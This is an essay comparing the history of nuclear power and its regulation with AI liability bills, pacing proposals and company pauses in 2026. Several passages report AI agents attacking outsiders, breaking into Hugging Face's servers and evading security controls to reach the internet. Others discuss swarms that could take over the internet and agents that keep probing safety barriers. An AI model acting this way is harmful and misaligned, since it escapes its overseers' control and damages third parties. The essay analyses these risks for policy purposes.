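A company planned to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, between Detroit and Toledo. Fast breeders make more fuel than they use, and engineers understood them much less well than ordinary reactors. In 1956 the safety panel told the Commission that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The Commission granted a construction permit anyway, on the understanding that the company would settle the safety questions before asking to operate the plant. The Commission also resisted giving the panel's report to Congress.

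Anderson asked whether a separate agency should regulate the industry. The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, objected, and his staff had some good arguments. Qualified regulators were scarce and would prefer to work where the research was done, and a single agency could weigh safety against the benefits of a new source of energy. But its judgement would be hard to trust while it was also trying to prove that the industry could succeed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) traces the troubles of Rasmussen's study to this promotional role, because officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely.

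The Commission lost the public's trust in the early 1970s. In 1971 a federal court harshly criticised it for neglecting environmental hazards. At hearings on emergency cooling the next year, opponents accused it of stifling a staff member who disagreed with its position. The White House and members of Congress were also planning a larger agency for all kinds of energy. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission, giving its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research and weapons work to a separate energy agency.

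### Proposals to limit AI companies' liability

On 4 February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced SB 3444, a bill that would limit liability for AI catastrophes. According to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, and PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, a company that develops frontier AI would not be liable for "critical harms" from its model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published reports on safety and transparency. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that critical harms involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, and that the protection would apply even if the model had helped somebody make a nuclear or biological weapon.

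OpenAI backed the bill, saying its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a rival bill that would require safety plans and reports of dangerous incidents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that companies are usually responsible under the law on highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, so a victim does not normally have to prove recklessness.

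SB 3444 is more generous to companies than Price–Anderson was. The 1957 act capped what the nuclear industry would pay but guaranteed victims several hundred million dollars, whereas SB 3444 has no fund for victims. SB 3444 could also protect a company completely from lawsuits over 100 deaths, though not over 99.

OpenAI also lacks the argument that won nuclear companies a limit on their liability in 1957. General Electric could credibly threaten to stop building reactors, because they were a small and unprofitable part of its business and an accident could have ruined the rest. AI companies have kept building without a limit on their liability, even though Anthropic has told its investors that insurers might be unable to cover the worst accidents. Most of these companies' value comes from AI, so they would lose nearly everything by stopping. Their losses are also already limited in practice,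 because a company whose damages exceeded its whole value would go bankrupt and the victims would bear the rest.

Washington has moved mostly towards more liability since the July attacks. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal penalties for the makers and users of advanced AI that does harm. In October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

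Anthropic has sought a limit that would restrict regulators rather than victims. It wrote a confidential draft bill that would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). OpenAI's favoured bill has no provision for the government to stop a release.

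### Where the reactor comparison breaks down

A reactor accident can contaminate only a limited area, because the reactor holds a limited amount of radioactive material, which thins out as it spreads and gradually decays. Brookhaven's worst case could contaminate up to 150,000 square miles, according to Nuclear Monitor, an area slightly larger than Montana. Copies of an AI system, however, can run anywhere there are suitable computers. Congress could argue about whether $500 million was enough because everyone assumed that the damage would end somewhere. That assumption can't be made about a lasting loss of control over AI.

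A reactor also has no aims, which affects how its risk is calculated. Suppose three barriers each fail once in 100 tries. If one fault tests each barrier once, and the barriers are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. An agent whose aim is to get through can keep trying. With 200 independent attempts at each barrier, it has an 87 per cent chance of getting past each one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and a 65 per cent chance of getting past all three. OpenAI's agents spent days looking for such gaps. A fault tree that treats an agent like a faulty valve could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of several hundred thousand.

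Finally, a utility needed the Commission to approve its plans before it built a reactor, and to approve the finished plant before it loaded fuel. Lagoona Beach shows that an agency that promotes an industry can regulate it leniently, but the company there still had to answer the safety questions in public before it could start. No American law requires an AI company to get a licence before it trains or releases a model. The export controls on Claude Fable 5 came only after it had gone on sale. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe releases and override state AI laws.

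Limiting liability is easier to justify when companies are licensed. Holifield feared that a cap would make companies careless, but supporters of Price–Anderson could reply that inspectors would check the companies' work regardless of the cap. Without licensing, safety depends more on the fear of lawsuits. SB 3444 would remove much of that fear for an AI company that publishes a safety plan, and Munis found nothing in the bill to enforce the plan.

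## The first nuclear power stations and the spread of ChatGPT

President Eisenhower signed the Price–Anderson Act in September 1957, three months before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened. Congress could debate who would pay for an accident while the industry was still tiny. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within months, before Congress had written any rules for it. The atomic precedent comes from a technology that killed people before it slowly became useful, whereas AI has so far done the reverse.

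### From Hiroshima to Shippingport

The bomb came before the power station partly because governments chose that order. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists, finished two reports, one on a uranium bomb and one on uranium as a source of power. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Outline History of Nuclear Energy*, the committee saw considerable promise in a "uranium boiler", which could also supply radioactive materials to replace radium, but did not think it worth pursuing during the war. The American reports that Churchill received from 1943 described a program that cost over a billion dollars and included no work on any use of atomic energy except the bomb.

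The bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. An experimental reactor in Idaho generated a trivial amount of electricity in December 1951, but no reactor supplied a public grid until almost nine years after Hiroshima. *Seeds Of Chernobyl* (Chapple, 2024) describes how a reactor at Obninsk began to feed the grid of a small town near Moscow on 27 June 1954. Queen Elizabeth II switched on the supply from Calder Hall in the north of England on 17 October 1956, according to EBSCO's *First Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Opens*. Shippingport in Pennsylvania followed on 2 December 1957, exactly fifteen years after Fermi's first reactor ran in Chicago.

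| Station | Year | Electrical output | Where the design came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obninsk, Soviet Union | 1954 | 5 megawatts | A reactor for making plutonium |
| Calder Hall, Britain | 1956 | 50 to 60 megawatts from each of four reactors | Built partly to make plutonium for British bombs |
| Shippingport, United States | 1957 | 60 megawatts, later 150 | A reactor for submarines |

All three designs were related to military designs, so the weapons program had already paid for much of the research. The stations were still small. The largest American reactor today produces about 1,400 megawatts, 280 times as much as Obninsk.

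In August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the laboratory at Oak Ridge began sending radioactive isotopes to hospitals and researchers. Franck's committee had expected such materials to be the field's main benefit, and they came well before the electricity the public was waiting for.

### Nuclear power's share of electricity

Nuclear power took another generation to become a significant source of electricity. The American figures below come from the *Monthly Energy Review* (2018) of the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, except those for 2025, which come from the EIA's *Nuclear explained*. Most of the world figures come from IndexMundi's *World*, which republishes International Energy Agency data, and the 2025 figure comes from the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026).

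| Year | Share of US electricity | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.1% | under 1% |
| 1970 | 1.4% | 2.0% (1971) |
| 1980 | 11.0% | 7.8% |
| 1990 | 19.0% | 16.9% |
| 2000 | 19.8% | 16.7% |
| 2010 | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| 2025 | 17% | 9% |

Twenty-five years after Hiroshima, reactors supplied less than 1.5 per cent of American electricity. Nuclear power's share of world electricity passed 10 per cent in 1983 and peaked at 17.6 per cent in 1996. Reactors generated more electricity in 2025 than in any earlier year, but their share has fallen by about half since the peak because total supply grew faster. Renewable sources had about the same share as nuclear power in 2000 and now have 34 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *The world is getting more of its electricity from renewables*.

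Experts overestimated the growth of nuclear power even when they had decades of data. In 2007 the IAEA's cautious projection had world nuclear capacity rising from 370 gigawatts to 447 by 2030. Capacity was 400 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Nuclear power still brought a large benefit, though not quite the promised one, since nobody in 1945 was promoting atomic energy as a way to avoid carbon dioxide emissions. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, estimates that since 1970 reactors have avoided 43.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that gas-fired stations would have released, more than the whole energy sector now emits in a year.

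### Strauss's prediction

In 1954, the year Obninsk opened, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission told an audience of science writers that it was not too much to expect that Americans' children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted that they would know famine only from history, travel safely at great speed, and live far longer as science overcame disease. AI leaders now use the word "abundance" for a similar list of benefits.

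For decades afterwards, supporters of nuclear power argued that Strauss had meant fusion rather than fission. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, made the fullest case in 1980. It cited a biographer, former Commission staff and Strauss's son, and suggested that Strauss did not name the power source because the government's fusion program was still secret.

Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, reports in the agency's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found no evidence in Strauss's papers that he meant fusion. The speech and his staff's suggestions for it dealt with fission. A few days later, when radio interviewers asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", the old name for reactors, he repeated the prediction and said the day might be close at hand. When he disclosed the fusion program in 1955, he called its prospects very long-range. The fusion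 defence looks like an attempt to excuse a bad forecast.

The electricity companies disliked the phrase from the start. The trade magazine Electrical World called it a delusion, and the president of a Cleveland utility called it a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Strauss had told his audience that a government body ought not to make predictions and that he was speaking for himself, but few people remembered this. The head of the agency that promoted and regulated reactors could not easily speak as a private citizen when he made predictions, and neither can the chief executive of an AI company.

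### What reactors cost

The Cleveland executive was right about the costs. Uranium is cheap, but a reactor is expensive to build, and its customers have to repay that expense. Engineers usually compare plants by "overnight cost", the price of construction if it took no time and so incurred no interest.

The construction cost of American reactors rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for some completed after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in 2010 dollars, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* (2026). Construction that once took 40 to 60 months came to take 150 to 200. Regulators issued new safety requirements while plants were being built, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. The United States also built dozens of different designs, so crews learned little from earlier projects.

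Whether American reactor costs had to rise is still in dispute. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Their summary, the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes the American rise as an outlier and finds that rising costs are not inherent in the technology. South Korea, which built the same design repeatedly, cut its costs by about half between 1972 and 1997. Pielke adds that China's newest reactors cost about $1,300 per kilowatt, a quarter of what its first large one did.

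*A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) objects that overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, are incomplete and misleading. The objection is strongest for slow projects. If a company spends evenly through construction and pays 8 per cent interest, the interest adds about 23 per cent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 93 per cent to one that takes fifteen. The only American reactors both started and finished this century, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, had an overnight cost of about $10,800 per kilowatt, but their full cost of $35 billion works out at about $15,700 per kilowatt.

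So nuclear power did not become too cheap to meter anywhere, but the weaker forecast that it would be cheap failed mainly in some countries. The investment bank Lazard estimates that electricity from a new American reactor costs $175 to $255 per megawatt-hour over the plant's life, compared with $40 to $98 for large solar farms (Utility Dive, 2026). The atomic scientists had not promised cheap electricity, so their record on this point is better than the officials'.

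### ChatGPT's first users and what AI has delivered

Klyman and Piliero note that ChatGPT reached one million users within days of its release. Altman said in October 2025 that 800 million people used it every week, and more than a billion people now use AI. ChatGPT spread this fast because OpenAI offered a free version and people already owned the phones and computers they needed. By contrast, a utility that wanted nuclear electricity had to spend years building a power station.

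The number of users does not measure benefit, however, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week counts as much as a programmer who works with it all day. The closest equivalent to nuclear power's 17 per cent share of American electricity would be AI's share of the work people do, which is much harder to measure.

Studies of particular workplaces have found gains in productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-service workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour. Beginners gained most, and the most experienced workers gained little. But gains on one task may not reach wages or the wider economy. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations where chatbots should help. Users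 reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no change in pay or hours by 2024.

Both studies cover assistants that answer questions, not the agents that now do a day's programming by themselves, so they probably understate what AI can do in 2026. Customers are willing to pay for AI, but Anthropic's revenue doesn't measure how much they gained from it, and some are still experimenting.

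In medicine, the clearest evidence of benefit comes from narrow AI systems. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help read breast scans found 29 per cent more cancers and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. Biologists now routinely use AlphaFold's protein predictions. There is less evidence so far that general models benefit patients. The drug candidates that Claude Mythos 5 designed are an impressive laboratory result, but researchers still have to find out whether any is safe and works in people.

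### Why a demonstration matters

In 1945 the atomic scientists could point to two destroyed cities. Franck's committee had wanted to show the world the bomb in an empty place because it expected words alone to be unconvincing. AI leaders have no comparable event to point to. Klyman and Piliero list, as one difference between AI and nuclear weapons, that AI has not yet caused mass deaths.

The nearest thing to a demonstration of AI's dangers is OpenAI's July incident. Amodei (2026) treats it as a warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but concedes that it is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. His argument depends on people imagining the same behaviour in a more capable system. The physicists also asked people to imagine something worse, a war with thousands of bigger bombs, but they were extrapolating from a catastrophe that had already happened.

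Daily use makes the extrapolation harder to accept. The public first knew atomic energy as a bomb, and the power industry then had to persuade people that a reactor was different. It first knew AI as a program that helps with homework and email. Hundreds of millions of harmless conversations are good evidence that ChatGPT is safe for those uses, but poor evidence about how a thousand agents would behave with an impossible task and weak supervision. OpenAI's model was far more likely to attack outsiders in such a test than under the conditions its customers get, a difference that sensible people can easily overlook.

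People may also resist a warning that threatens something they already enjoy. Restricting atomic energy in 1946 would have denied voters only a benefit they hoped for, whereas restricting AI now could take a tool away from nurses and programmers who use it.

### Amodei's two horizons

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei says he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years (2031 to 2036). He also worries that in six to twelve months (March to September 2027) a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that one operator controls. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the scale to grow if AI becomes more powerful without adequate safeguards.

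These dates complicate the idea that AI has reversed the atomic order. Small benefits have come first, but in Amodei's forecast the first very large danger arrives at least four years before the cures. For the claims that matter most, he puts danger before plenty, as the physicists did. The danger and the cures also depend on the same progress. The danger would continue while medicine advanced, because the systems that could cure diseases in the 2030s would be more capable than the swarm he fears in 2027.

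In his 2024 essay, Amodei counted his five to ten years for the cures from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he thought could come as early as 2026. He now counts from the present. The two essays are consistent only if powerful AI is arriving about now, which is a stronger claim than the sentence about diseases seems to make.

### Time to build institutions

The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima and nearly four after Eisenhower proposed it. The Shippingport nuclear power station opened the same year. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, reactors supplied about 2 per cent of the world's electricity. Civilian nuclear power therefore grew slowly enough for governments to create inspectors while the industry was still small. Its slow growth did not hold back nuclear weapons, which four countries besides the United States had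 tested by the end of 1964.

AI's institutions do not have such a head start. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, ChatGPT appeared the next year, and the act came into force in August 2024. A government that began drafting a similar law in September 2026 and worked at the same speed would finish in early 2030, well after Amodei's swarm. Even the extra year or two that he hopes to gain by slowing development is shorter than the more than three years the AI Act took.

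Rules can also cost more when they come late. Pielke reports that American reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and finished afterwards had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. AI developers can change software faster than builders can change a reactor, but a rule that forces a company to withdraw a model once thousands of businesses rely on it would still cost much more than one the company knew about in advance.

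The absence of an AI Hiroshima does not by itself explain why AI lacks governance, though. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, calls it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they could not prevent that spread. Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to share civilian technology and limit weapons, but also to make nuclear development look legitimate and draw attention away from the bomb. Governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof.

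The Soviet response supports her. The American test in July 1945 made little difference to Stalin's bomb program. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki the program gained a high profile, and by November workers were building a secret city in the Urals for its plutonium reactors. The bombings frightened people into listening to the atomic scientists, but they also convinced a rival government that it needed the weapon. A disaster caused by AI might similarly lead to a treaty, or it might convince generals everywhere that they had fallen behind.

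The bombing of Hiroshima probably changed public belief more than it changed institutions. The physicists gained an audience but did not achieve international control of atomic energy.

### The case for a slower future

Some researchers think Amodei expects abundance far too soon. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose economic effects will unfold over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from building useful products and from the slow process of adoption, in which firms change their habits, staff and rules. The electrification of factories is the kind of example they use. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when engineers redesigned whole factories around many small motors.

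Nuclear power spread at a similar pace, taking 33 years from Shippingport to reach 19 per cent of American electricity. But much of that time went into construction, which a software company largely avoids. A better reason to expect AI to change the economy slowly is that work in hospitals, courts and building sites takes more than a clever answer. The Danish result is what we would expect if this is right, at least for the early chatbots. Amodei would reply that a system able to run its own experiments removes much of the delay, but nobody has yet shown this in a hospital.

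Slow adoption is much less reassuring about the danger. Patients, trials, regulators and doctors can each delay a cure, but a swarm of agents can harm people who have not adopted it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers even though the company had not redesigned its business around them. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy and Amodei about the botnet. That would be the worst combination, because the danger would spread as quickly as software while the benefits waited for institutions to change.

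### Checking the forecasts

Strauss predicted in 1954 that his listeners' children would have electricity too cheap to meter, but he gave no specific date. Children born that year still had electricity meters in their homes when they turned 50. Amodei's two forecasts are better because both have deadlines.

The warning has the earlier deadline. Amodei predicted that by September 2027 a swarm of agents would be able to seize and hold a large part of the internet. Because he predicted an ability rather than an attack, testers can check it without waiting for a disaster. They can release agents into a sealed copy of a large network and measure how far they spread and how well they survive attempts to remove them. Without such tests, if 2027 passed without an attack, it would be hard to know why. The agents might have been too weak or trained to behave better, or companies might have listened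 to Amodei and contained them. Many people would conclude that he had raised a false alarm, and would discount his next warning.

If the companies slow down as he asks, both of his dates will slip, and neither delay will prove him wrong. This makes it hard to judge him by results, as with any forecast meant to prevent what it predicts.

The promise will take longer to check, and people may disagree about which diseases "most major diseases" covers. Drug trials offer an earlier test. Testing a new treatment in people often takes six years or more, so most cures that arrive by 2036 would have to enter trials by about 2030 unless trials become much faster. Amodei thinks they will, because trials can quickly show that a drug works when its effect is large. If he is right, doctors should see unusually large effects in early trials for several major diseases before the end of this decade.

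## Attempts to slow down: Szilard's secrecy campaign and the 2026 call to pace AI

Amodei thinks a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet by September 2027, and he runs one of the few companies that could delay this. The atomic physicists had that kind of power only briefly, after the discovery of fission and before governments took over their research. Szilard spent those months asking his colleagues to stop publishing so that Germany would not learn from them how to make a bomb.

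### Szilard's campaign of 1939 and 1940

News of fission reached American physicists in January 1939. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was looking for the spare neutrons that a chain reaction needs. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and suggested that physicists might have to keep their results to themselves. Joliot did not reply.

Szilard also had to win over Fermi, who was then at Columbia University and thought a bomb was only a remote possibility. Szilard later recalled that the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote when it is the chance that you will die. Fermi still disliked secrecy but agreed to go along with it.

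In March the teams in Paris and New York both found the neutrons, and Joliot's team published at once in Nature. Fermi and Szilard sent their papers to the Physical Review but asked the editor to hold them. Meanwhile Victor Weisskopf, another émigré physicist, cabled colleagues in France and Britain to propose that everyone wait. The British were willing. Joliot's team replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work. The Physical Review then printed the New York papers, and on 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released 3.5 neutrons. Within days, scientists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German government about the military and economic possibilities, probably because of that article.

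Secrecy worked better in 1940, with Europe at war. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which asked authors to hold back anything dangerous. The journals printed the withheld papers after the war with the dates they had arrived, so nobody lost credit by keeping quiet, which was one of the main reasons a scientist might refuse. But the system was voluntary, and in June 1940 the Physical Review still printed the discovery of element 93, which decays into plutonium.

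### What the secrecy achieved

Szilard's best claim to have hindered Germany concerns graphite, a cheap material that can slow the neutrons in a reactor as long as it does not absorb too many of them. In 1940 Fermi's group found that very pure graphite absorbed few enough, and Szilard pressed Fermi to keep the measurement secret. The next year Walther Bothe measured graphite's absorption in Heidelberg and got a figure that was much too high, because his samples were impure. The German program turned to heavy water, which it could get in quantity only from a plant in Norway. If Fermi had published, Bothe might have found his mistake.

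Historians dispute how much this mattered. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, did identify the impurities, and army officials seem to have decided that purifying graphite would cost too much. By 1942 the German army had concluded in any case that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. That year the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

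Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts as a lesson for AI and, according to Hatz, found at best limited or ambiguous success. She thinks the campaign probably helped bring about the later censorship and made physicists more aware of where their research could lead. Toby Ord is more sceptical about secrecy because Soviet spies got so much information out of the Manhattan Project. He expects even an AI project guarded as closely as Los Alamos to leak its key ideas, so its rivals would stay close behind. He therefore rejects plans that leave safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, when the leading project would have very little time to do it.

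Besides campaigning for secrecy, Szilard helped Einstein write the August 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb and urged him to support American research on the chain reaction. He wanted everyone to slow down, and when that looked unlikely he wanted his own side to build the bomb first. By the summer of 1945 the physicists had handed the bomb to the army and could only send petitions, one of which Truman apparently never saw. Today's AI leaders are therefore more like Szilard in 1939, when he still had results of his own to withhold, than Szilard in 1945.

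### Amodei's September essay

Anthropic had already raised the idea of slowing down in June 2026, when its report *When AI Builds Itself* warned that AI might be designing and training its own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the report came days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was zero chance of a slowdown and Elon Musk would never agree to one.

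Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had concluded that spending more on safety was no longer enough, both because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He attributes the acceleration mainly to recursive self-improvement, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

Amodei explains that he did not want a pause in 2023, when Musk and others called for one, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. Studying them to learn how to control later models, he says, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong, so an extra year or two would now be useful. This argument is persuasive about laboratory work but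 less so about government, because he also wants time for public deliberation, which legislators could have used just as well in 2023.

The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified. Training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

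Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman agreed within hours that the industry needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and adds that Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres. Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also agreed, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, disagreed.

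### OpenAI's slowdown of Astra

OpenAI had already slowed down on its own a month earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported on 8 August that the company had paused some internal work on an upcoming model called Astra. Astra was far better at hacking than its predecessors and might be able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published ten days later, attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the threshold that the company's safety rules call "Critical".

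The pause was a more serious step than Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Mythos Preview, because it affected training and testing as well as the date of sale. But it did not last long. OpenAI had released Astra by the autumn and released an improved version in November. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet.

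Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that such temporary changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and said the companies still seemed to lack serious controls to put in place during the extra time. His complaint applies to the Astra pause. OpenAI decided when the pause began, what it covered and when it ended, and outsiders could not check whether it had made the model safer.

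### The November essay and the proposed law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turns the September plan into an outline for a federal law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh lists its five parts:

- A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
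- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test the models and could block both release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do inside banks.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of ability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

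In June Amodei had asked for mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November outline extends the rules to models that companies use only internally, which matters because OpenAI's July attackers were mostly copies of a model it had never released.

The newest idea, a waiting period, is meant to stop a chain in which each model builds a better one faster than people can check the results. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If every model had to wait that long before working on its successor, the chain could have at most four to six links a year, however quickly the models worked. Anthropic has begun its own trial of a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26. Training also takes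 time, so real chains would be shorter. The limit also depends on how the law defines "significantly more capable", because under some definitions a company could avoid the wait by taking many small steps.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to at least January, so that it can protect the weights from theft and improve the models' alignment. If Ord is right about leaks, protecting the weights first is sensible, since a company that slows down and then has its weights stolen loses its lead. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. Parekh notes that Amodei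 calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

Outside Anthropic, the results so far are mostly statements. The White House has published an accord on superintelligence that recommends evaluators across the industry, and has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far superintelligent AI may surpass people but call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Congress has not passed the law Amodei wants.

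### Are the companies already free to slow down?

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, replied sarcastically to Altman's essay that it was a pity nobody could do anything about the pace of AI. Szilard needed Joliot's consent for his secrecy campaign to work, but a chief executive can simply postpone a training run.

A company that slows down alone can delay the most advanced AI by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. Suppose the leading company delays its next model by six weeks. If the rival is twelve weeks behind, the most advanced AI arrives six weeks later than it would have. If the rival is three weeks behind, the delay is only three weeks, because the rival gets there first. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so no company by itself can provide the extra year or two he wants.

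The same reasoning applies to countries. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so if they all stopped for a year, Chinese companies would probably catch up. He proposes tightening controls on chip exports to lengthen that lead, while also trying to reach an agreement. Huang has long opposed him on China, and export controls cost Nvidia sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei and Mowshowitz may be right about a delay of a few months, but a two-year delay would need Chinese cooperation or much stronger controls than the present ones.

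Antitrust law is a further obstacle to acting together. American law forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, because cartels raise prices that way. In September Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need the government's support. Physicists in 1939 could make any agreement they liked about publishing. Antitrust law explains why there is no joint slowdown, but it does not excuse a company from slowing down by itself, which the law allows.

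The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that Giansiracusa was too pessimistic, at least about short delays. Investors did not punish Anthropic for its delay, and its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, to $98.85, according to Parekh. That made each founder about $1.8 billion richer on paper, before the pledge to give most of it away. Nolan also mentions weekend rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption, so the delay may not explain the whole rise. Still, the rise makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that its shareholders would not allow it to slow down.

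Other critics object to who would write the rules. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei in August of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. When Amodei proposed pacing, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that the plan would end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Before either essay appeared, Amodei told Fortune (2026) that he tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting firms below a certain revenue. That answers the charge that he wants to crush start-ups, but not the worry about open models, which would face the same tests once they came near the frontier.

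Karpf accepts that AI needs restraint but does not want the industry to decide on it. He points out that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily would be much weaker. If the company's backers paid them as much as its own engineers earn, they would not be independent, and if somebody else paid them far less, they would soon apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

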